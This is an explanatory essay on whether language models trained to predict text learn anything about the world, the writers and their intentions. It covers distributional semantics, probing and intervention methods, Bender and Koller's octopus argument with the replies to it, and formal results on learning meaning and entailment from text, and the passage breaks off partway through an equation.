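# Whether a System That Predicts Text Can Model the World, the Writers and the Intentions Behind It

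## What is the difference between modelling text and modelling what produces it?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such programs. Engineers make one by adjusting the numerical settings of a neural network until it predicts well on a very large collection of documents. The people who wrote those documents had beliefs and purposes and lived in a physical and social world, but the training data contain only their writing. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists therefore disagree about whether such a program has learned only the statistics of text or also something about what produced it.

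### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word: "rain" may be one token and "umbrellas" two, "umbrella" and "s". The model takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Course notes such as LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models* write this as

p(next token | previous tokens)

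where the vertical bar means "given". Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

p(the cat sat) = p(the) × p(cat | the) × p(sat | the cat)

The same program can write, too. It draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it and predicts again.

During training, the program receives a penalty at each position of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. An algorithm then adjusts the network's settings slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The penalty depends only on how well the program predicted the tokens, not on whether a sentence is true or why anyone wrote it.

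### The distributional hypothesis

Linguists asked what patterns of words reveal about meaning long before anyone trained a network to predict text. In *Distributional Structure* (1954), the American linguist Zellig Harris defined a word's distribution as the sum of its environments, meaning the other elements that occur with it and their positions. As a collection of sentences grows, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in almost the same environments, except in sentences that contrast them, such as one explaining that an oculist is an eye-doctor under a fancier name. "Lawyer" shares some of these environments but seldom appears in sentences about eye examinations. Harris proposed that the difference in meaning between two words corresponds roughly to the difference between their environments.

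Linguists now call this the distributional hypothesis. In *Distributional Semantics*, Boleda (2026) says that similar meanings cause similar uses, and that researchers can therefore infer meanings from uses.

The slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" comes from the British linguist Firth (1957), in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955*. His example was the word "ass", which habitually follows "you silly" and "don't be such an". Firth called this company collocation and warned that it was only part of the context. He thought a full description of an utterance also covered the participants, what they did, the relevant objects and the effect of the words, but that a linguist could give this description without considering anyone's intentions.

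In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) found that Harris and Firth had divergent theories of language. Harris treated language as a pattern detached from its surroundings, whereas Firth, who had learned from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, began with the social situation. They say computational linguists quote Firth but mostly follow Harris. This matters here because a collection of text preserves which words occur together but omits most of the situation in which they were used.

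Word vectors turned the hypothesis into a method. A word vector is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that gives the word's position in a space. Early methods computed the vectors from counts of how often words occur together. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced a method, now known as word2vec, that trains them by prediction instead. One version predicts a word from the four words before it and the four after it. The other, called Skip-gram, takes a word and predicts its neighbours up to ten places away. Words with similar neighbours need to yield similar predictions, so training moves their vectors closer together.

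Directions in the space also carry information. Subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the one for "Germany" gives a point whose nearest word is "Berlin". Mikolov and colleagues tested nearly 20,000 such analogies and accepted only the exact expected word. With vectors of 640 numbers, trained on 320 million words, Skip-gram got 55% of the semantic questions right, against 9% for an older kind of network trained on the same data. The search excluded the words in the question, which makes the task easier. Word patterns reflect facts about the world, such as which city is the capital of which country, and a fairly crude method recovers many of them.

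It is less clear what a word vector models. Westera and Boleda (2019) point out in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment* that the vector for "cat" summarises occurrences of the word, not encounters with the animal. Knowledge of the word includes that it is a common noun, that it rhymes with "hat" and how speakers use it, whereas knowledge of cats includes that they have fur and four legs. Being a cat entails being an animal, but being the word "cat" rules out being the word "animal". A reader can still learn something about cats from the vector, since how speakers use the word depends partly on what cats are like.

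Boleda describes large language models as a generalisation of distributional semantics, with a bottom layer of token vectors that works much like a set of word vectors. Word2vec assigns "mouse" one vector, whether it means the animal or the computer device. A large language model computes a new vector for each occurrence, using the text before it, and repeats the computation through many layers. The open question is what the vectors in those later layers contain.

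### The causes behind the text

Statisticians call whatever produced a set of data its data-generating process. For text, the process includes the writers, their beliefs and aims, and the situations they wrote about. A latent variable is a quantity that influences the text but is not itself written in it, such as the weather on the day of a diary entry that never mentions the weather. Let w stand for one complete hidden situation. Then

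p(text) = Σ p(w) p(text | w), summed over all w

The probability of a text is the sum, over all possible situations, of each situation's probability multiplied by the probability that it would lead to this text. If it rains on 30% of days, and a diarist mentions her umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones, the probability that an entry mentions the umbrella is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

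The equation is a theorem of probability, so it holds however a program arrives at its predictions. One program could count that 31 entries in every 100 mention an umbrella and store that number. Another could store how often it rains and how often the diarist mentions an umbrella in each kind of weather, then combine the two. This second program could also revise its odds of rain as the entry goes on, and theorists call those running odds a belief state. The number 0.31 isn't enough to work out how often it rained. If it rained on half of all days, and the diarist mentioned an umbrella on 60% of rainy days and 2% of dry ones, the result would be the same.

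The two programs illustrate two readings of a language model. On the distributional reading, the model captures only which tokens occur with which others, however intricate the pattern. On the representational reading, it has internal states that stand for what produces the text and uses them to make predictions. A network could fit the first description for one subject and the second for another.

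The literature has no agreed pair of names for these readings. Critics speak of "stochastic parrots", and researchers on the other side speak of "world models", meaning internal representations of an environment's states and how those states change. The terms "strong" and "weak", which Westera and Boleda take from the linguist Alessandro Lenci, belong to a related dispute about whether a word's distribution *is* its meaning or only correlates with it. Sahlgren (2008) took the strong side, arguing that distributional representations are full accounts of linguistic meaning under the assumptions of the distributional approach. Someone who agrees with him can accept the distributional reading of language models and still hold that the models capture meaning.

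### Same answers, different mechanisms

Correct output does not show whether a system models only the text or also what produces it, as a lookup table and a calculator illustrate. The table lists the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, which takes 10,000 entries. The calculator adds the last digits, carries a one if necessary and adds the first digits. Both give the same answer for every pair in this range.

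The table and the calculator fail differently when someone tampers with them. Changing one entry in the table makes one answer wrong, while disabling the calculator's carry from the last digits makes 4,500 of the 10,000 sums wrong, each by ten. The calculator can also add 100 + 7, for which the table has no entry, although a larger table would include it.

No language model can be a plain table of this kind. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^47 ten-token sequences, far too many to store, so a network that predicts well on new text must compress what it has seen. But the compressed form might still be a record of word patterns, with nothing that corresponds to rain. Success on new sentences is evidence against memorisation, but it is consistent with several other mechanisms.

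Harris had met the same difficulty in studying human speakers. A linguist who knew "periodic", "periodicity" and "analytic" could have predicted the word "analyticity" before logicians used it. The correct prediction would not show that speakers already had a habit of adding "-ity" to such words, because they might have formed the habit only when they needed the new word. Harris was confident that the structure he described held in the language. He treated whether it also existed in the speakers as a separate factual question that required evidence from outside the description.

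### Three separate questions

Disputes about language models often run together three questions:

- Is the information about the world in the text?
- Does a trained network extract that information and use it?
- Does extracting and using it amount to meaning or reference? (Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world that it picks out.)

Suppose a collection of travel diaries records journey times between towns but contains no map. If the trains run in straight lines at a constant speed, enough journey times determine the layout of the towns, apart from its scale, its orientation and whether it is a mirror image. This follows from geometry and would be true even if nobody had ever built a neural network. However, the layout can't include a town that no diarist visited, and Emerson (2020), in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, notes that text leaves most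 real-world entities unmentioned.

A network trained on the diaries need not use the geometry. It might just memorise the journey time for each pair of towns in the diaries, and then fail on pairs that no diarist had travelled between. Researchers can tell whether it has combined the times into a layout of the towns only by examining the network or running a well-chosen test of its behaviour.

Suppose a network has learned the layout of a group of towns and relies on it to predict new journey times. A philosopher can still ask whether any part of the network refers to Lyon, or whether the layout would fit any other towns with the same spacing equally well. Westera and Boleda hold that speakers refer and words do not, so on their view even a perfect internal map would not by itself give the word "Lyon" a referent. For example, when Boleda says "The cat is sleeping" on a particular afternoon,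 she means her cat Lola, and a listener needs more than a general knowledge of cats to work out which cat she has in mind. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment about an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable also concerns meaning, so finding a map inside a network does not directly answer it.

### Probes

To find out what a network contains, researchers often use a probe, a small model trained to read a particular property from the network's internal activity. This activity consists of the lists of numbers that each layer computes, one list for every token. The researcher runs many diary entries through the network, saves these lists and labels each one with that day's actual weather. The simplest probe multiplies each number in a list by a weight, adds up the products and outputs "rain" if the total passes a threshold. The researcher fits the weights on some of the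 entries and tests the probe on the others. High accuracy on the test entries shows that the weather can be read from the activity.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the weather. To find the entry for 47 + 38, for example, the lookup table has to take in the digits 4, 7, 3 and 8. A probe on those digits can add the 7 and the 8, compare the total with ten and determine without error whether the sum involves a carry, but the probe is doing that arithmetic, since the table never carries. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple, running the same probe on an untrained network and checking whether it can learn scrambled labels equally well. These precautions help to show that the trained network contributed to the probe's success, but they cannot rule out that the network computed the property at one layer and did not use it in any later one.

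### Interventions

An intervention tests whether a network uses the information it encodes. The researcher changes the network's internal activity and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In the calculator, switching the carry from one to zero during 47 + 38 should change the answer from 85 to 75. In a language model, the researcher can shift the activity along the direction that a probe associated with rain, or replace it with activity from a run on a different entry. If the network uses the information about the weather, a shift from rain to dry should make "umbrella" less likely and leave predictions unrelated to the weather roughly unchanged.

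The more specific the predicted change, the stronger the evidence when it occurs, because nearly any large disturbance will alter the output. A large change to the activity can put the network into a state that no real text would produce, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. The direction may also correspond to more than one property, so that a change meant to affect the weather also affects the diarist's mood. Even without these problems, a successful result shows only that the network uses this activity for the predictions the researcher tested. Deciding whether the activity represents rain itself, or only the ways people write about rain, requires a theory of representation.

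### Pretraining and post-training

Engineers call next-token prediction on a large body of text "pretraining", and most arguments about learning from text concern a network at this stage. In post-training, developers then train the network on example conversations, so that it answers a question where a pretrained network might continue with more questions. They ask people which of two answers is better and adjust the network to make the preferred kind more likely. They also set tasks that a program can check, such as mathematical problems or computer code, and reinforce the outputs that receive a reward. In these last two kinds of training, people or programs judge the network's own output, which gives it feedback that a fixed collection of documents cannot.

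The input has also changed, since newer multimodal models take in visual information as well as text (Boleda, July 2026). A developer of a current assistant can therefore combine text with pictures, human preferences and task rewards. An argument about what a network can learn from text alone may not apply to such a system, and what researchers find inside it may not have come from text. If an assistant tracks the layout of a room, it may have learned to do so from photographs of rooms or from rewards for completing tasks. To attribute that ability to text, an experimenter has to train a network on text alone and check whether the ability still appears.

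## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and the language technology researcher Alexander Koller argued that a network trained only on text could not learn what the text means, however much text it was given. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They were responding to researchers and journalists who wrote that language models such as Google's BERT "understand" or "comprehend" language.

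### Form, intent and conventional meaning

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents (what speakers want to get across or bring about), and M is the set of pairs (e, i) where a speaker can use e to evoke i. For example, M pairs "Open the window!" with the wish that the listener open a certain window. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

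Most expressions can serve many intents. "It's cold in here" may be a complaint, a request to shut the window or a reason for moving a meeting. Linguists use the term conventional meaning, or standing meaning, for what stays the same across these uses. Bender and Koller write the pairing of expressions with conventional meanings as C ⊆ E × S. A speaker with an intent i picks an expression whose conventional meaning s suits it. The listener recovers s from the words and uses what she knows about the situation and the speaker to work out i. If a man says a photographer asked him to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to guess that this means a pose with one hand inside his coat.

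Bender and Koller argue that a learner given only text receives only members of E. Intents are not expressions, and conventional meanings need an interpretation outside language, such as a way of checking whether a sentence is true in a model of the world. They conclude that text does not carry enough signal for learning M or C, and that this holds a priori, whatever the design of the learner. This conclusion depends on the assumption that a learner cannot recover what the data do not contain, which they support with thought experiments rather than a proof.

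### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't visit or see the islands, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time he can accurately predict how B will answer A. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A, pretending to be B.

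O may well go undetected while A makes small talk, because such messages mostly serve a social purpose and a reply only has to fit what came before. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O can't build it because he doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. He may notice that these words appear in similar contexts to "nails" and "mangos", and send what B used to say on those subjects: "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think O has nothing useful to tell her, because answering requires reasoning, inventiveness and the ability to map words to real things. They add that A would now discover the deception if she survived.

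Two variants narrow the problem to learning the meaning relation. In one, a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but not on the results of running it, and then has to give a program's output. In the other, a system trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous, and intentionally so, because they want the reader to ask what the training data lack that makes the tests unfair.

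### Searle and Harnad

The octopus thought experiment has two well-known predecessors. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room full of Chinese books. He gives good answers to questions in Chinese by following rules for looking things up in the books. Outsiders think the room understands Chinese, but according to Searle nothing in it does. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the question of how symbols get connected to anything other than more symbols. His example was a person who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to other Chinese words.

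Searle assumes that someone has supplied rules that work, and he asks whether following them amounts to understanding. O starts with no rules and must infer them from messages, so Bender and Koller ask what a learner could get from such data. Unlike Searle, they expect the imitation to break down.

### Whether the octopus would be found out

Bender and Koller argue that O has not learned meaning. They also predict that a learner of this kind "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". This prediction depends on the extra assumption that some conversations cannot be kept up without meaning. Searle would have agreed that O has not learned meaning, but he would have rejected the prediction.

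Readers argued mostly about the forecast. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long analysis of the dispute, Michael (2020) stresses that the story was an illustration, not a diagnostic test. He quotes Bender's remark in the conference chat that the point was what O's input lacked, not whether O could fool A.

Bender and Koller tried the tests on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They gave it the bear emergency as the opening of a story. In one continuation, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked it to continue "Three plus five equals". Of the five continuations, four gave seven, six, ten and five, and one gave no number. They concluded that GPT-2 couldn't do such sums, and they would argue that no pure language model could.

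That conclusion did not last. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen put several of the prompts to GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, with some extra prompting, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. In another test, people trying to tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones were right only 52% of the time. Five years later, *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) described language models as performing at human level or better on analogies, synonyms and textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

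These successes refute the claim about arithmetic, since GPT-3 had learned by predicting text. They don't refute the thesis or, strictly, the general forecast, which is only that there is some test the learner would fail. The bear advice is also weak evidence of understanding. As Michael points out, GPT-3's training data almost certainly included park-service advice on bears, whereas A's emergency was meant to be new to O. When a current assistant predicts a program's output or helps someone with an unfamiliar repair, its success doesn't show what can be learned from text alone, since its training has usually gone beyond text.

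GPT-2's failures were poor evidence too. It was trained to continue web text plausibly, and plausible text can contain mistakes, such as a character in a story getting a sum wrong. Michael gives the example of BERT, whose top guess for the blank in "A robin is not a ___" was "robin". BERT could make this error without being ignorant about robins, because people rarely write down the obvious. "Pigs fly" may be a more common phrase than "pigs walk", so a good predictor of text will sometimes rank a falsehood above a truth that it has the information to identify.

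### Recovering what the data leave out

Statisticians regularly estimate quantities that no data set records, so something can be missing from the data and still be learnable. Michael's example is the hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes over time according to fixed probabilities and affects how likely each observation is. Suppose each observation is a diary entry that may mention an umbrella. With enough entries and strong assumptions about the form of the model, a statistician may be able to work out that there are two kinds of day, how often one follows the other, and how often each leads to a mention of an umbrella. She could not work out which kind is rainy from this calculation, but one yes-or-no answer from somebody who was there would settle it. She could reasonably say that she already knew something about the weather before getting that answer.

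Michael makes the same point with colours. Suppose O learns from the cable where every colour word lies on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. He doesn't know what any of the scales look like. He then follows the cable to the surface and asks A to show him the two ends of each. After these six demonstrations, he can pick out green things and lavender things, although nobody has shown him either colour. Michael says O learned the meaning of "lavender" "partly underwater, and partly on land".

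Bender granted part of this in the conference chat. She wrote that text has a great deal of structure, so a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle get a long way. This narrows the thesis to the claim that some part of meaning cannot be learned from text, and that without it the rest stays unconnected to the world. How large that part is remains open. Michael thinks it could be quite small. Colours are a favourable case, though, because three scales are enough to place them all. Nobody has a comparably short list of scales from which O could work out how rope behaves when A pulls on it.

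### Unit tests

Java code on GitHub offers a toehold of its own. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a function returns the right value. The line

assertEquals(square(7), 49)

checks that squaring 7 gives 49. The text of the code therefore contains inputs paired with outputs, which the Java test was supposed to withhold. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java in this way. But they said that its developer would first have to equip it to identify and interpret unit tests, and they counted this as partial grounding. Their conference slides, which the University of Washington's *Neural language models* reprints for a linguistics course, rule it out in advance: the learner gets the code with "no understanding of what unit tests mean".

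Michael replies that a predictor needs no such equipment. When the text so far reads "assertEquals(square(7),", the next token is nearly always the value of the function, so predicting that token well amounts to running the code. Other clues are less direct, such as the fact that a number used to pick out an item in a list almost always falls within the list's length. Michael also cautions that programmers choose which cases to test, and if they choose systematically, a learner may be unable to separate their habits from the rules of the language.

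Michael's argument is the stronger one about Java, but it supports less of his case about English. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as a function from inputs to outputs, and both of these can be written down. A body of text can therefore contain both programs and their meanings, and the same is true of arithmetic. But English words also refer to physical objects, such as coconuts, which text cannot contain. Evidence from code, including later experiments on networks trained on programs, therefore applies most directly to subjects where the meanings are themselves strings of symbols.

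### Matching one structure to another

A map without place names can still be matched to a landscape if its pattern of distances is irregular enough. Anders Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, thinks that words can be matched to things in a similar way. Søgaard distinguishes inferential semantics, which covers relations between pieces of text, such as that buying a car implies buying a vehicle, from referential semantics, which covers the link between words and things. The vector for "dog" does not resemble a dog, but the distances between word vectors may match the distances between representations that another system has built from pictures.

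A toy example shows how the matching works. Suppose the distances between three unknown words in a language model are 1 from x to y, 4 from x to z and 4.5 from y to z. In a vision model, the distances are 1 from dog to wolf, 4 from dog to lemon and 4.5 from wolf to lemon. The distances match only if x is dog, y is wolf and z is lemon. If dog and wolf were equally far from lemon, swapping them would fit just as well, and further measurement could not show which assignment was right. The layout of towns recovered from journey times was ambiguous in the same way because its mirror image fitted equally well.

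Søgaard relies on two kinds of evidence. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by lining up the vector spaces of two languages, without any translations to start from. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax or relations among words. Others have found that language models and vision models arrange concepts in similar ways.

The evidence from dictionaries is the weaker of the two. Matching English words with French ones connects text to text, and it could work because English and French speakers write about similar lives. Bender and Koller anticipated this kind of evidence. They admitted that their conclusion would seem to be contradicted if systems trained without example translations became as accurate as those trained with them, but suggested that accurate translation may not require understanding.

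The similarity between text and pictures is a stronger objection, particularly to the test with unlabelled photographs. In that test the system has both the text and the photographs and lacks only the links between them, which a close enough match between the two structures could provide. O is worse off because he has no pictures of the islands to match the text against. Some alignments also need a few known pairs, which serve the same purpose as the demonstrations on the beach. Søgaard distinguishes "weak" referential semantics, a link to some representation of the world, from a "strong" link to the world itself, and claims evidence for at least the weak kind. He also thinks that models can inherit reference through chains of communication, as causal theories of names suggest.

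### Meaning as conceptual role

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the DeepMind researcher Felix Hill question whether words need links to things in the world to have meaning. They defend a conceptual-role theory, on which a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. One example is the concept of a postage stamp. A stamp could be made of clear glass, be too small to see or exist only online, and a country of intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possible stamps, so a list of them can't fix the concept. They share a role instead, in that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, the concept of a stamp changed too.

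Their other examples include "justice", which has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which cannot have one. These examples are evidence against the view that reference determines meaning, but weaker evidence against Bender and Koller, who define meaning through communicative intents and allow those intents to concern abstract or hypothetical worlds. Bender and Koller do, however, deny that relations among expressions count as meaning. They compare these relations to a kind of "deep syntax", which a learner could perhaps get from form but which leaves out what people use language for.

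Piantadosi and Hill also give an example from physics. The equation f = m · a defines none of its three terms, yet people think meaningfully about force, mass and acceleration by knowing how the three relate, even if they have little idea what force or mass ultimately is. The equation also shows a limit of the theory. It stays true if m and a are swapped, so mass and acceleration have the same role in it. Other facts from physics distinguish them, such as that acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes. A large web of relations may remove every such ambiguity, but that depends on the relations, just as matching words to pictures depended on the distances.

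Piantadosi and Hill expect that conceptual roles can be inferred from text because those roles helped to produce it. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity causes them. Mathematicians have also shown that the geometry of a system with many dimensions can sometimes be reconstructed from a single series of measurements. Neither comparison proves that text is rich enough to reveal conceptual roles, and Piantadosi and Hill treat that as an empirical question. In their view, only the relations among a model's internal states can show which meanings it has, so its training data alone can't rule meaning out.

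The two sides are closer than their main claims suggest. Piantadosi and Hill accept that O lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, and compare him to people who talked about water before anyone knew that it was H₂O. Bender and Koller accept that BERT has probably learned "something about meaning", though they call what it learned a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. They disagree about whether an incomplete set of relations already amounts to some meaning or only reflects it.

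### Parrots, memory and children

The phrase "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, describes language models as systems that string words together by probability without meaning anything. The paper dealt largely with the risks of ever larger models. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) lists among these risks environmental damage, financial cost, poorly documented training data and synthetic text that misleads people. Piantadosi and Hill object to the comparison because a language model, unlike a parrot, has rich internal states that determine what it writes. They also think large models probably implicitly plan what they write, though less well than people do.

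Some critics of the octopus argument argued that, with enough text, O would have seen a reply to nearly everything. Bender and Koller answered that people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This rules out a lookup table, but not a learner that compresses what it has read. Søgaard notes that most language models can memorise only a small fraction of their training data, and infers that they must use semantics to guess the rest. This doesn't follow, because patterns among words might be enough.

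Bender and Koller also deny that children learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from a person who played with them, but not from recordings. Toddlers picked up a new word from someone who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from a voice behind a screen. These studies are good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about what text contains. The recordings contained the differences between Mandarin sounds, which are a matter of form, so the infants did not fail for lack of information.

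### Bender's later restatements

Bender still makes this argument. In slides for a talk, Bender (2024) wrote that "corpus model" would be a better name than "language model", because such a system models how word forms are distributed in a collection of text. In a February 2026 lecture, she repeated that a learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form, and put more weight on communication as something people do together. She says this includes reading a book by a distant author, because readers still form a picture of the author's mind even though they can't ask what the author meant.

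In one of her examples, from earlier work with the linguist Alex Lascarides, A says she is wondering whether to take her umbrella and asks B whether it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks she should take it, and B protests that he never said so. They disagree about what B committed himself to by answering, though they agree about the weather and what "yes" means. That commitment isn't stated in his reply, but it affects what he says next, so a system that tracked it would be better at predicting his protest.

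## What could a perfect predictor of text recover about the world?

Real language models train on a limited amount of text and predict it imperfectly, so their failures may come from poor training and not from anything missing in the text. Theorists remove this complication by imagining a perfect predictor, which has unlimited data and gives every text the probability with which people would write it. Even this predictor could not distinguish between two worlds in which people would write every text with the same probability.

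### Assertions as clues

The dispute over Java and unit tests led to the first formal results. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could infer from assertions like those in unit tests, which programmers mostly expect to pass. They point out that ordinary language has similar clues, since someone who writes "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" usually believes that the two descriptions refer to the same animal.

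In Merrill and colleagues' model, every expression has a value in each context, where a context is the text before and after it. In a language of sums, "2+6" has the value 8 when "+4" follows it. The learner can ask an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. For "4" and "2+2" the answer is yes. The learner chooses its own questions, whereas a reader of real code has only the assertions that programmers happened to write. They deliberately gave the learner this extra help, because a learner that fails even with the oracle would also fail with only the assertions in a body of text.

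"Understanding" here means only that the learner can emulate the language, which takes two programs. The first, the emulator, turns each expression into a representation and may query the oracle as it does so. The second, which has no access to the oracle, takes two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions have the same value there. The learner has emulated the language if these decisions are always right. It need not recover the values themselves. It could represent "2+6" and "5+3" by any code, provided that the second program can tell that their values match. The same two programs must work for a whole class of languages, since the learner isn't told in advance which language it will get.

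### When every expression has one value

Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it makes sense. The language of sums is strongly transparent, but Python and English are not, because x can be 2 in one Python program and 7 in another, and "she" refers to different people in different conversations.

Their Theorem 1 states that a learner can emulate any strongly transparent language. In the proof, the learner represents an expression by going through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first. It queries the oracle on whether each string has the same value as the expression, with no text around either. It stops at the first match and outputs that string's position in the order. For both "2+6" and "5+3", the search stops at "8". The search always ends because it eventually reaches the expression itself.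 Two expressions get the same position exactly when they have the same value, and strong transparency guarantees that a comparison made without surrounding text also holds in every other context. The comparison program therefore only has to check whether two positions are equal.

This search would be too slow to use in practice, but the theorem is about whether the information is available. The theorem also shows how little this kind of understanding requires. The emulator represents "2+6" by the position of a string in a list of strings, which would work equally well if the digits stood for something other than numbers.

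### A threshold that no finite search can find

The negative result, Theorem 2, concerns a class of small Python-like languages. Each contains programs of the form

def leq(): return n < M
print(leq())

along with versions that end in print(True) instead. Here n is any whole number, written out in digits, and M is a constant whose value the programs never state. M is 0 in one language, 1 in another and so on, and in one further language it is infinite. To emulate the language it faces, the learner has to get right, for every n, whether leq() has the same value as True, which means whether n is less than M.

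Suppose M is infinite and the learner asks about n = 5, n = 80 and n = 1,000. The oracle answers yes each time. It would give the same answers if M were 1,001, so the learner ends up with the same representations for both languages. But when n is 1,001, leq() is true in the language with infinite M and false in the other. The comparison program receives the same representations either way, so it must be wrong about one of the languages. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the learner has to stop at some point, and a larger finite M would produce the same answers.

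Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key because anyone who knows it can run every program, but assertions alone don't reveal it. They think the theorem strengthens Bender and Koller's claim that assertions in code do not always give a learner enough information to learn what the code means.

The theorem has less to do with text than this suggests. If the learner could run the programs, each run of print(leq()) would show whether n is less than M, as the oracle's answer already does, and no finite number of runs could distinguish an infinite M from a very large one. Scientists face the same difficulty when they infer a general law from a finite number of observations. The standard of success is also very strict, since a learner that is right about every n up to a billion but wrong beyond it fails. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find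 M by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities. For numbers up to a million, that takes about 20 questions. They leave a probabilistic version of their definition, which would tolerate some errors, as an open problem.

The model also differs from natural language. In the model, the value of an expression depends only on the words around it, so "the dog" would have to refer to the same dog wherever those words appeared, whichever dog the speaker was looking at. Merrill and colleagues think such differences, if anything, make English harder to learn than their model, but they say they have proved nothing about natural languages. They also acknowledge that English text offers clues besides assertions of equality.

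### Entailment from pairs of sentences

One such clue is what people choose to say next. Someone who has just written "I have two cats" is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or with "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is a much more natural continuation. Merrill, Wu and colleagues give this example in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), where they test a theory that Merrill helped develop in 2022. The theory concerns entailment. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation where x is true.

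The simplest version assumes speakers who are truthful but otherwise choose at random. A speaker who believes that the situation is w picks one of the sentences that are true in w, each with equal probability, and then picks again. She stops when she picks an end mark, which counts as true in every situation. Let N(w) be the number of options that are true in w, including the end mark. The probability that a text begins with x followed by y is then

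p(xy) = Σ p(w) / N(w)², summed over situations where x and y are both true

and the probability that it begins with x said twice is

p(xx) = Σ p(w) / N(w)², summed over situations where x is true

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

p(xx) − p(xy) = Σ p(w) / N(w)², summed over situations where x is true and y is false

Every term in this last sum is positive, so the difference is zero only if there are no such situations, which is what it means for x to entail y. Therefore x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx).

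Suppose John has 0, 1, 2 or 3 cats, each with probability 1/4, and people who know the number write about his cats. They can write "at least one", "at least two" or "at least three", or stop. If John has no cats, they can only stop. The other cases are as follows.

| John's cats | Sentences that are true | Options, with the end mark | Probability of this case and a given pair of true sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
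| 1 | at least one | 2 | 1/4 × 1/4 = 36/576 |
| 2 | at least one, at least two | 3 | 1/4 × 1/9 = 16/576 |
| 3 | all three | 4 | 1/4 × 1/16 = 9/576 |

"At least two" followed by "at least one" is possible if John has two or three cats, so its probability is 16/576 + 9/576 = 25/576. "At least two" said twice is possible in the same cases, so it has the same probability. The test therefore correctly shows that "at least two" entails "at least one". "At least one" followed by "at least two" also has probability 25/576, but "at least one" said twice is possible if John has one cat as well, which raises its probability to 61/576. These probabilities differ, so "at least one" does not entail "at least two". A learner could get both results from the probabilities alone, without knowing what a cat is or what "two" means.

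The situations in this proof are the ones writers believe they are in. If no writer ever believed that John had exactly one cat, "John has at least one cat" would pass the test for entailing "John has at least two cats". The test therefore could not distinguish a belief that every writer shares from a consequence of what the words mean, even with more text from the same writers.

### Speakers who weigh information against effort

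Real speakers do not choose at random among everything they believe. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people try to be truthful and informative without saying more than they need to. A more realistic version of the theory builds this in. After saying x, a speaker who believes w says y with a probability proportional to

exp(i(y | x, w) − c(y))

where i is the information that y gives a listener who has already heard x, and c is the effort of saying y. Writing $ for the end mark, the test for entailment becomes

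log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$) = 0

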